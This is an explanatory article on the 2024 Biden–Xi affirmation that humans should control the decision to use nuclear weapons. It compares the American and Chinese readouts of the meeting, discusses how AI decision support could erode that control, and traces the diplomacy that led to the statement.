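# The 2024 Biden–Xi affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

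## How could AI weaken human control over nuclear weapons?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. This statement, the Lima affirmation, appears in both the US and Chinese accounts of the meeting. It was the first time the two countries had said this together.

As far as outsiders can tell, people in both the United States and China already control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that control in two ways. A government could let a machine give the order, or a leader could still give the order while software determined most of what the leader knew at the time. The second change is harder to notice because the leader's formal authority stays the same.

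### From the sensor to the launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. The American system is much better documented than China's. It has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the "always/never" rule that governs it. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements are in tension, because a change that makes the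 system faster helps with "always" but may make "never" harder to guarantee.

Warning of a missile attack starts with sensors. US satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it fires, and ground radars can detect the missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. Officers want both because they work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

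Next, analysts on warning teams at two military commands report the launch to their commanders and say how confident they are that it is an attack, Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. High confidence, supporting intelligence and an existing crisis all make it more likely that someone wakes the president. More senior people usually join the emergency conference as the threat looks more serious, but in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring in the president at once.

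Advisers then present the options. Military planners have written these in advance, matching weapons to targets under guidance that the president approved. They revise the options constantly. For example, if Russia dismantles some missile silos, planners remove those silos from the target list. A short version of the options travels with the president in a briefcase. One former military aide compared it to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also ask for a different option, or wait to see whether the attack is real.

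If the president chooses to strike, he proves his identity with a code, and a command centre sends a coded message to the missile silos, submarines and bombers. The crews check the message against their own codes and launch.

### Who decides

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Council wrote this authority into policy in 1948, and later administrations have kept it. The president need not consult anyone and, as Knight-Boyle points out, can order a launch even if every adviser objects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control of nuclear forces, military advisers may advise the president but must then transmit and carry out the order.

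Less is publicly known about China. Saunders (2021) testified to a US congressional commission that civilian Communist Party leaders are the critical actors in deciding whether to authorise a strike, and that the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces under Xi, controls authorisation and execution. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*, drew on Chinese officers' textbooks and military newspapers to reach the compatible conclusion that the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top political leadership, must both authorise use. Outsiders do not know how the two bodies would reach a decision in a crisis, or whether Xi could in practice give the order alone.

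Cunningham found that Chinese leaders have consistently put strict control ahead of readiness to fire. They kept warheads in a mountain depot in Shaanxi province, apart from the missiles, and she found no evidence that they had authorised lower commanders in advance to launch if Beijing were destroyed. The missile force has also had an "automated" command network since about 1998. It carries orders, intelligence and live video, and lets headquarters reach a launch unit without going through the intermediate levels. This removes some people from the chain of command, but the leadership still decides whether to launch.

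### How many minutes there are

How much this machinery matters depends on when a country plans to fire. China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. For decades its forces planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. In the 1980s they built a network to detect nuclear explosions on Chinese soil, which would be very strong evidence of an attack.

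Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands, when the evidence of the attack is sensor readings. The United States keeps this option open, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under time pressure might use it before ground radars had added to the satellite data. China appears to be acquiring the option too. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of Defense assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", which the department likens to launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In 2019 Cunningham thought China was about a decade away from being able to adopt such a posture.

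She also recorded a dispute among Chinese strategists. Some doubted that launch on warning was consistent with no first use, since a country that launches on a false alarm has used nuclear weapons first. Others thought it imprudent because it leaves little room for error. If China does adopt the posture for part of its force, it will probably have to stop storing warheads separately from those missiles, because there would not be time to bring them from Shaanxi in the minutes before launch. It would then lose a very effective safeguard against hasty or unauthorised use.

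An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to arrive. If radar confirms the attack ten minutes into the flight, fewer than twenty minutes remain for analysis, advice, decision, transmission and launch. Faster software appeals to nuclear planners mainly because they have so little time.

### A machine that gives the order

Military writers classify automated systems by how far people can control their actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. Supervision by a human on the loop can fail when time is short, because the supervisor may need three minutes to understand a problem but have only one minute to stop it.

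Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers nicknamed the "Dead Hand", is the closest thing to a machine that gives the order to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built it to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow. Special command rockets would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below. The system's existence and basic mechanism are well documented. The Soviet Union tested it in 1984 and put it on duty soon afterwards. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

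The rockets only relay an order, so they do not by themselves make it a case of machine control. The United States had a counterpart, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which Cortino and Murphy date to 1961 and which could broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them.

Accounts differ on whether a person or a machine would have given the order in the Soviet case. Popular accounts describe a doomsday machine that fires by itself once its sensors detect nuclear explosions. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system and whose account the journalist David Hoffman presents in *The Dead Hand* (2009), three conditions had to hold: the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, contact with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. A few duty officers in a deep bunker would then launch the rockets. Hoffman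 reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but that the authorities rejected it. His account is better sourced than the popular ones, though it relies heavily on the recollections of insiders, and the system's present state is secret.

Even on Yarynich's account, which keeps a human in the loop, the officers in the bunker would have had permission in advance, no superior to ask, and no information except their instrument readings. It is hard to say whether they would have been making a decision or completing a procedure.

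### A machine that shapes what the leader sees

Public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow this scenario, though without formal commitments. Its researchers argue that AI's military effects depend more on organisations' training, doctrine and routines than on what any single model can do. Most of the plausible uses are decision support, in which software sorts data, assesses a situation or proposes options but does not give the order. Such software could be used at nearly every stage of nuclear decision-making.

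An AI model could sort the heat plumes and radar tracks that sensors detect into attacks and everything else. It would have to learn from simulated attacks, because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. Because attacks are so rare, even small error rates matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier checks the sky once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so it would report a nonexistent attack roughly every two years. Today, a second, independent sensor is supposed to catch such errors. If one model merged the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, an error in the model could affect both, and officers would lose their cross-check even though no one had decided to remove it.

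AI could reduce the number of analysts who handle targeting data. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes a 2021 forecast by a US government commission about AI in combat operations generally. At the time, targeting data passed through a series of people between sensor and weapon, and the commission expected AI to automate some of those stages. Automating them would speed up the process, but it would also remove people who might point out that the data looks wrong.

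Software may be most able to steer a leader unnoticed by drafting the strike options the leader chooses from. Planners can already draw up new options during a crisis if the president asks for them, and a model could do it much faster. But a president with ten minutes to decides chooses from the options presented, and whoever or whatever drafted them has already discarded the alternatives. Lawyers now check throughout the planning process that options comply with the law of armed conflict, and it isn't obvious how they would keep up with options that a model produced in seconds.

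An adversary's AI could also weaken human control, even in a country that has put no AI into its own nuclear forces, by forging data or messages that mislead a leader or a crew. Cortino and Murphy include AI-enabled deception, along with cyberattack, among the threats that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must withstand.

These cases all involve automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It includes acting on a wrong alert and missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. A human in the loop is a safeguard only to the extent that the human might refuse, and automation bias makes refusal less likely. The Biden administration seems to have recognized part of the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for actions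 critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them.

There is also a serious argument that AI could strengthen human control. People under extreme stress read data badly, and software that sorted it faster could give a president more time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" with a human still in the loop. Much depends on how the saved time is used. If analysis takes one minute instead of five, the president could have four more minutes to deliberate, or the military could build a faster plan. Kimball fears the second outcome, in which operations move too fast for humans to oversee the decisions and the plans behind them.

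Both sides can cite the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

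Petrov's former commander, General Yury Votintsev, made the incident public in the 1990s. Its outline is not in serious doubt, but how close it came to causing a war is uncertain. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have waited for the ground radars, which showed nothing. But US–Soviet relations were very bad that autumn, and no one can know how the Soviet leadership would have responded to a confirmed warning.

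A better classifier might have recognised the sunlight and not sounded the alarm. But Petrov judged that the alarm was false because he had independent knowledge of how wars start and distrusted the system because it was new. An officer who had seen a much better system be right for ten years would have had less reason to doubt it.

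## What exactly did the two governments say in Lima?

The Lima affirmation is one sentence in a much longer summary of the meeting. Each government published its own summary, known as a readout, which the other side does not sign. In its readout, the White House (2024) wrote that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

That sentence is in the middle of a paragraph on AI. The White House began the paragraph by saying that the two governments had held talks on AI and supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. Building on these, the two presidents affirmed a need to tackle the dangers of AI, work on its safety, cooperate more across borders and promote AI "for good for all". The nuclear sentence comes next, and the paragraph ends with the two leaders stressing the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully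 and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

### What Beijing published

The English readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 08:28 on 17 November, when it was still the evening of the 16th in Peru. It contains the same thirteen words as the American text, from "the need" to "weapons", but the ministry wrote that the two presidents "stressed" the need, while the White House wrote that they affirmed it. The ministry also left out the passage on AI risks and safety and the sentence on military AI.

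China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's statement posted at 12:04 the same day, has "affirmed" in the nuclear sentence and includes both passages missing from the ministry's readout. Without this statement, a reader comparing the two readouts could reasonably conclude that Xi had accepted the nuclear sentence and balked at the rest. The statement uses the verbs "affirmed", "affirmed" and "stressed", in the same order as the White House paragraph. The remaining differences are small, such as "make AI safer" where the Americans had "improve AI safety". The spokesperson listed all of this among the "common understandings" that the presidents had reached. The most likely explanation is that the two sides had settled the whole paragraph and the ministry shortened it for the readout, though outsiders can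 infer this only tentatively. It is unclear why the ministry would have shortened it.

### The Chinese original

The state news agency Xinhua published the Chinese text of the readout under the names of two reporters, Han and Yang. It is as short as the ministry's English readout, and one long sentence covers everything the presidents said together about AI, including the nuclear point. In translation, the two heads of state said that their governments had had a candid and constructive dialogue on AI governance and had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions. They affirmed the need to strengthen international cooperation and promote AI for good and for all, and that there should continue to be human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

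The verb in the Chinese sentence is *queren* (确认), "affirm" or "confirm". The usual Chinese word for "stress", *qiangdiao* (强调), appears several times elsewhere in the readout, for instance in Xi's points about Taiwan, but not in this sentence, so the English translation seems to have introduced "stressed". The contrast between Washington's "affirmed" and Beijing's "stressed" therefore probably means nothing, though it can look like a sign of Chinese reservations.

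The key noun is *jueding* (决定), "decision", which matches the English. The clause is grammatically ambiguous and, out of context, could also mean that the two countries should stand by a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. Beijing evidently did not mean this, since both of the ministry's English versions have human control "over the decision".

| Text | Verb governing the nuclear line | AI risks and safety | Military AI |
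|---|---|---|---|
| White House, readout | "affirmed" | included | included |
| Han and Yang, Chinese readout | *queren*, "affirmed" | absent | absent |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, English readout, 08:28 | "stressed" | absent | absent |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview, 12:04 | "affirmed" | included | included |

The nuclear line was the final sentence in the main body of the Chinese readout. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that this might reflect China's reluctance to agree to it. China may well have been reluctant, but the placement is weak evidence of that. In the spokesperson's fuller version, only the wording on military AI follows the nuclear line before the subject changes, so once the ministry cut that wording, the nuclear line was bound to come last.

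### Two summaries and no joint document

Each government published its own readout of the Lima meeting, choosing what to include and how to describe it. Biden and Xi signed nothing, and their governments issued no joint communiqué. On subjects other than the nuclear affirmation, the two accounts differ considerably. In the Chinese readout, Biden states that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence" and does not seek to change China's system. Neither assurance appears in the American readout, where he opposes unilateral changes to the status quo from either side.

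The two governments sometimes described the same points of agreement differently. Both listed seven ideas for managing the relationship, such as preventing conflict and upholding the UN Charter. Beijing called them "common understandings on the guiding principles" for relations between the two countries, while the White House wrote only that the leaders had stressed the importance of these ideas.

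Thirteen identical words are therefore notable. Each government was free to paraphrase, and neither did, which suggests that officials had fixed the wording beforehand.

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, later called the affirmation the two presidents' "first substantive joint statement" on the national-security risks of AI (Sullivan 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). In diplomacy, a joint statement usually means one text that both governments issue. Sullivan was right that the two countries had taken the same position in the same words, but they had not issued a joint statement in that usual sense.

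Sullivan had also told reporters in Lima that the sentence would appear "as an agreement in our readout". The White House readout did not use the verb "agreed" at all. The Chinese ministry used it, but for keeping up communication and coordinating macroeconomic policy. Using the verb would not have made the readout a treaty, but its absence shows that "agreement" was Sullivan's description and not part of the text.

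### The wording

Biden and Xi affirmed a *need* to maintain human control. This is weaker than promising "We will maintain human control", because a government can affirm a need without committing to meet it. The Chinese text uses *ying* (应), "should", in the nuclear clause and "it is necessary" in the clause on AI cooperation, but the ministry translated both as "the need to". "Should" sounds more like a rule of conduct, but the Chinese clause has no grammatical subject, so it doesn't specify who should maintain control.

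The word "maintain" (*weichi*, 维持, in Chinese) presupposes that humans already control the decision, so neither government had to change anything to comply. Neither described the arrangement it meant to preserve, which makes it hard to tell when human control has begun to weaken. Outsiders can describe the US arrangement from public documents, but not China's, because they do not know its procedure in a crisis.

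The two governments did not define "human control" either. The Chinese phrase is control by *renlei* (人类), a word for human beings collectively. It distinguishes people from machines but does not specify which person must have control. On a literal reading, the decision could be made not by the president or Xi but by a duty officer with advance permission to launch, like the ones in the Soviet Perimeter bunker.

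How much the human must do is less clear. A leader who approves whatever a machine proposes has the last word, but it's debatable whether he controls the decision. "Control" could therefore mean only final approval, or it could require a good deal more, and neither readout favours one reading over the other.

The narrowest phrase in the statement, "the decision to use nuclear weapons", refers to one step in the chain from sensor to launch crew. Detecting an attack, assessing it and drafting strike options come before the decision, and transmitting and carrying out the order come after it. The earlier stages are covered only if human control over a decision also requires some human control over what leads up to it. That interpretation is possible and matters a great deal for decision support, but the two governments did not put it in writing.

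### The missing word

The English sentence does not mention AI. Its connection to AI comes from the sentences around it, so it matters that both governments put the affirmation in a paragraph on AI. The connection is closer in the Chinese original, where the nuclear clause is part of a sentence that mentions AI three times.

News reports added the missing reference to AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), an English item on the Chinese government's website, reports that the presidents stressed "human control, instead of AI" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report from the American public radio network NPR, says they agreed that any such decision should be controlled by humans, "not by artificial intelligence".

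These paraphrases probably match what the two governments had in mind, but they are narrower than what the governments wrote. The sentence affirms human control without naming an alternative, so it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, which would have used 1980s electronics to take the decision away from people. The sentence would rule out such a system whether or not it counted as AI.

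### How Sullivan explained it

Sullivan briefed reporters in Lima on the day of the meeting. In the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he presented the sentence as an important statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" and said the United States and China had never made it before.

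A reporter asked how imminent the threat was and what the agreement would look like in practice. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a long-term risk that two major nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". On this account, reaching an agreement mattered at least as much as its content. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he called human control over nuclear use a "straightforward proposition" to start with.

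Sullivan offered little detail about what would follow. When another reporter asked whether he was talking about arms control, he distinguished it from nuclear risk reduction. He said arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He placed the Lima sentence under both risk reduction and AI safety. He added that he was not predicting further steps and that China would decide for itself whether to take any.

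Reporters also pressed Sullivan on whether China had changed its position. He told them to ask Beijing, and then, according to the White House transcript, compared the meeting with the summit Biden had hosted at Woodside, California, a year earlier: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

Biden had about two months left in office. Asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

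### The longer American formula

The United States had already made a broader commitment twice in 2022. That July, it and its allies France and the United Kingdom submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments undertook to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use, which they described as long-standing policy. Unlike the Lima affirmation, this commitment appears in a single document that all the governments concerned submitted together.

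The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) contains a similarly worded promise by the Biden administration to keep a human "in the loop". The promise applies "in all cases" and covers the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. It comes at the end of a paragraph about preventing accidental and unauthorised launches. The word AI does not appear in the Lima sentence or in either 2022 commitment.

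The most important word in the 2022 American commitment that the Lima text omits is "informing", which extends the commitment to the warning data, the assessment of an attack and the options that advisers present to the president. The Lima text also omits "executing". If a president ordered a strike and software carried it out with no crew involved, a human would have made the decision, as the Lima text requires, but the United States would have broken its 2022 commitment. The Lima text has no equivalent of "terminate" either, so it does not cover the decision to stop using nuclear weapons once a war has begun. It also uses "the need to" where the American commitment uses "will".

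The longer formula applies only to "critical" actions, which the Department of Defense did not define. A human in the loop may also do no more than approve a machine's output, so the Lima phrase "human control" is arguably the stricter standard for the decision to use nuclear weapons, the only decision it covers. The working paper combines "control" with the wider scope, so its wording is the strongest of the three texts.

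The White House did not withdraw the 2022 US commitments when it agreed to the shorter sentence in Lima, and the Biden administration could keep to both. China had affirmed only the narrower Lima sentence. It had not joined the working paper, and NPR reported that it had never made a statement like the Lima one before.

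## How was the statement negotiated?

The United States spent about 21 months trying to persuade other governments, especially China, to publicly affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as it had done with France and the United Kingdom in 2022. Nearly everything known about this effort comes from American officials and journalists who spoke to them. The order of events is fairly clear, but accounts conflict on what Chinese officials said at the one meeting where the two governments discussed AI at length.

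### A clause that came and went

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department unveiled a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices that any government could endorse. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes its clause on nuclear weapons: "States should maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The drafters took this almost word for word from the 2022 working paper, in which three nuclear powers had made a promise about their own conduct. The declaration turned that promise into a standard for every state, including China.

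In a speech to the Arms Control Association that June, Sullivan said he wanted a global accord under which AI programs could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. He also offered to talk to China about nuclear arms without preconditions. An accord would have been a bigger diplomatic step than a declaration, but as the newspaper summarised it, this one would have covered less, because it concerned who authorises nuclear use and left out the "informing" stage.

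In November the State Department issued a revised declaration without the nuclear clause. By 1 November 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and the number soon passed 40. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the United Nations on 13 November that many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that AI and nuclear weapons was "an area that requires much more discussion". Her department had removed the clause so that it would not be a "stumbling block" for states considering endorsing the rest.

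Jenkins did not name the governments that had objected. Lawfare's legal commentary *Too Much Too Soon* treats China as one of them and says it is unclear who the others were. China may well have objected, but it did not endorse the declaration even after the deletion. The change probably mattered more to the states that did sign.

American policy had not changed. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, repeated the 2022 commitment in early November. But the timing was awkward. Two days before Biden was due to meet Xi, Jenkins was explaining why the United States had stopped asking the world for this assurance, while the White House was hoping to get something similar from China.

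### The attempt at Woodside

Arms control officials from the two countries had met in Washington a week earlier, on 6 November, for the first time in nearly five years. Kuramitsu (2023) reports in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* that the Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical measures to reduce risk. The Chinese foreign ministry listed subjects including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, and security in outer space. Neither government's account, as Kuramitsu reports it, mentions AI. The officials set no date for another meeting, and one senior American said afterwards, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them".

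On 11 November, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the presidents were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Their article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two unnamed sources.

Other reporting suggested a much smaller outcome. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* cited the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who thought that the governments might announce a working group on AI and that Beijing wanted to use one "to complain about tech controls". The US ambassador to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which was holding its summit that week, said he did not expect an agreement on AI.

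After the Woodside summit on 15 November 2023, Biden announced that the two countries would "get our experts together" to discuss the risks and safety of AI. He did not mention nuclear weapons. The New York Times, quoted in Lawfare, reported that the two sides had set up no formal discussions about AI in nuclear command and control. Biden's aides said instead that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat.

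It is hard to say how close the presidents came to a pledge at Woodside. The ban in the newspaper report went well beyond anything either government was likely to accept. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* pointed out that neither country had shown any willingness to accept a binding limit on military AI, and the United States was promoting its declaration partly as an alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons. The nuclear half of the report is more believable. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House was interested in engaging China on this subject, and the aides' remark about Sullivan and Wang implies that it was already under discussion. The sources may have known of an American proposal and mistaken it for a settled deal, when Beijing had at most agreed at Woodside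 to keep talking.

### Two private channels

Sullivan and Wang were already talking regularly. By the end of August 2024, Sullivan counted four meetings with Wang since May 2023. In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said that he and his Chinese counterpart had also prepared the proposal for AI talks that the presidents approved at Woodside.

They met in Bangkok in late January 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the meeting as twelve hours of back-to-back negotiations and the first high-level talks since the summit. If the aides' account after Woodside was accurate, nuclear use and AI should have been on the agenda. Neither man has publicly described any discussion of them.

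American and Chinese experts had been discussing the same question since October 2019, in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In this kind of meeting, which diplomats call "Track II", the participants do not represent their governments, though many have served in them or know people who do. Colin Kahl, who led the American side, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden. At a public event two months after Lima, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), he said the two teams had found that they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi had then "endorsed this principle".

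Kahl did not say when the experts had reached this agreement or whether anyone in Beijing had acted on it. His account therefore shows only that well-connected Chinese experts found the principle acceptable several rounds into a dialogue that their government tolerated. At the same event, the dialogue's Australian funder, Andrew Forrest, went further and attributed the presidents' progress to a glossary of AI terms that the two teams had published in August 2024. That seems unlikely, because American officials had been asking for the nuclear commitment for more than a year by then, and the sentence in the readouts contains no technical terms that a glossary would have clarified.

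### A public appeal

Official arms control talks stalled in the meantime. The presidents had agreed at Woodside to further consultations, but China then turned down a second meeting. A State Department spokesperson said that Beijing had not given "a substantive response to our suggested options", which included better crisis communications and advance notice of missile tests. China made its own proposal in February 2024, urging the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty on no first use among themselves.

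In early May Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly made the request on AI. According to Asia Financial, he said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of its nuclear weapons and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". He called such a statement "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour".

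Dean wanted a parallel declaration, which was about the least Washington could ask for. China could have made one alone, in its own words, without negotiating with the United States or disclosing anything about its forces. It did not do so that spring.

### What happened in Geneva

The AI talks that the presidents had approved at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Beforehand, an American official told the South China Morning Post's Bochen Han that the delegations would exchange views on technical risks but would not work towards "any particular deliverables". American officials also expected no joint statement. Each side was to explain how it defined "risk" and "safety", how it handled AI risks at home and what it thought about international governance, according to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024).

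The delegations met for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, The Japan Times reported later that month. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" in a short statement the next day or soon after. It said the Americans had stressed that AI systems should be safe and had complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but it did not mention nuclear weapons or military AI.

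In The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four participants gave a less favorable account of the meeting. They recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Bishop had predicted this the November before the meeting. Sullivan wrote in 2026 that the session "didn't produce any significant results", but that the two sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

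Accounts differ on whether the delegations discussed nuclear weapons in Geneva. Renshaw and Hunnicutt wrote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, a Reuters report from Lima, that the Geneva talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making", but did not say who believed this. The Japan Times had reported six months earlier that officials from both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmares such as "a computer-triggered nuclear war". The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that during the Geneva talks China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces.

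The source for that last report was Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva and was the senior White House official for technology and national security. He was speaking on the record at a conference on 24 June. The newspaper quotes his description of the American position, that autonomous systems should not come "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and his view that all countries "should sign up to that". But it gives China's answer only in the reporter's words, saying that China "does not agree" and had rejected limits on the use of AI in its nuclear forces.

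A Chinese official might have told Chhabra that China wanted to keep the option of automated launch, that it would not sign an American text, or that Geneva was the wrong place to discuss the matter. A reporter could fairly summarise any of these as a refusal. Xi affirmed the principle six months after Geneva, which would be a sharp reversal if China had rejected human control itself, but a much smaller step if it had only declined to sign a statement.

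Most likely, the Americans raised their policy, both delegations agreed that nobody wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, and the Chinese would not go further. This fits the Japan Times and the Washington Times. It also fits a weak reading of the Reuters sentence, since remarks about a nightmare scenario are not really a discussion of how either country makes nuclear decisions. Reuters may also have had less information, and its phrase "not believed" is a hedge.

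The make-up of the delegations supports the same conclusion. The White House listed American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science and technology ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator, the industry and information technology ministry, and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, headed by Wang Yi. Neither list includes a defence ministry or anyone from the armed forces. These delegations could have exchanged assurances about nuclear weapons, but they were poorly suited to discussing command and control in any detail. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the meeting "focused on AI military applications", which is hard to reconcile with the published agenda and the list of participants.

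Americans have also complained that China sent the wrong people. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that Washington sent leading technical experts and Beijing "sent diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". McGuire led policy on US–China AI issues at Biden's National Security Council, so he was well placed to know. But four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House list were not diplomatic. The two accounts may be compatible, because the list names only institutions. A ministry that regulates technology can send someone from its international department, and diplomats may have done most of the talking. McGuire also seems to overstate the contrast with the American side, since its co-leaders, Chhabra and Seth Center of the State Department, held policy posts too. He now argues for tighter export controls, and an account of a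 Chinese delegation interested only in chips helps his case, but the four participants who spoke to the Times remembered the same thing.

### From June to August

At the June conference, Chhabra defended the Geneva talks as a way to keep a channel open "if and when that becomes useful and needed", but said they were no place to negotiate over export controls. The transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), also records him saying that the United States had told Beijing the controls were meant to keep frontier AI from China's armed forces and intelligence services, and that any harm to the Chinese economy was a side effect. So the Americans would not discuss the subject the Chinese cared about most and, as far as anyone has reported, the Chinese were similarly unwilling to discuss the nuclear principle.

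Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful at the same event. He said China had been reluctant to enter any discussion implying limits on its growing arsenal, but "it's possible they may be prepared to talk about other issues". One of these was AI, and he thought both countries understood "on some level" the challenges it posed for military command and control, particularly nuclear command. Chhabra reportedly described a refusal that same morning, but they need not have disagreed, since a government can turn down a proposal in May and still be willing to discuss it in June.

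On 17 July China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending talks with the United States about a new round of arms control consultations, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. This changed little in practice, because the two governments had held no consultations since the first round in November 2023, and China had already declined a second before Dean's appeal in May. But the announcement closed the most obvious official forum for a statement about nuclear weapons. The AI talks had also stopped after one session.

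The remaining channel was between Sullivan and Wang. Sullivan flew to Beijing at the end of August for his first visit to China as national security adviser and held 14 hours of meetings. At his closing press conference, he said they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House transcript. That round never took place. He said nothing in public about AI and nuclear weapons.

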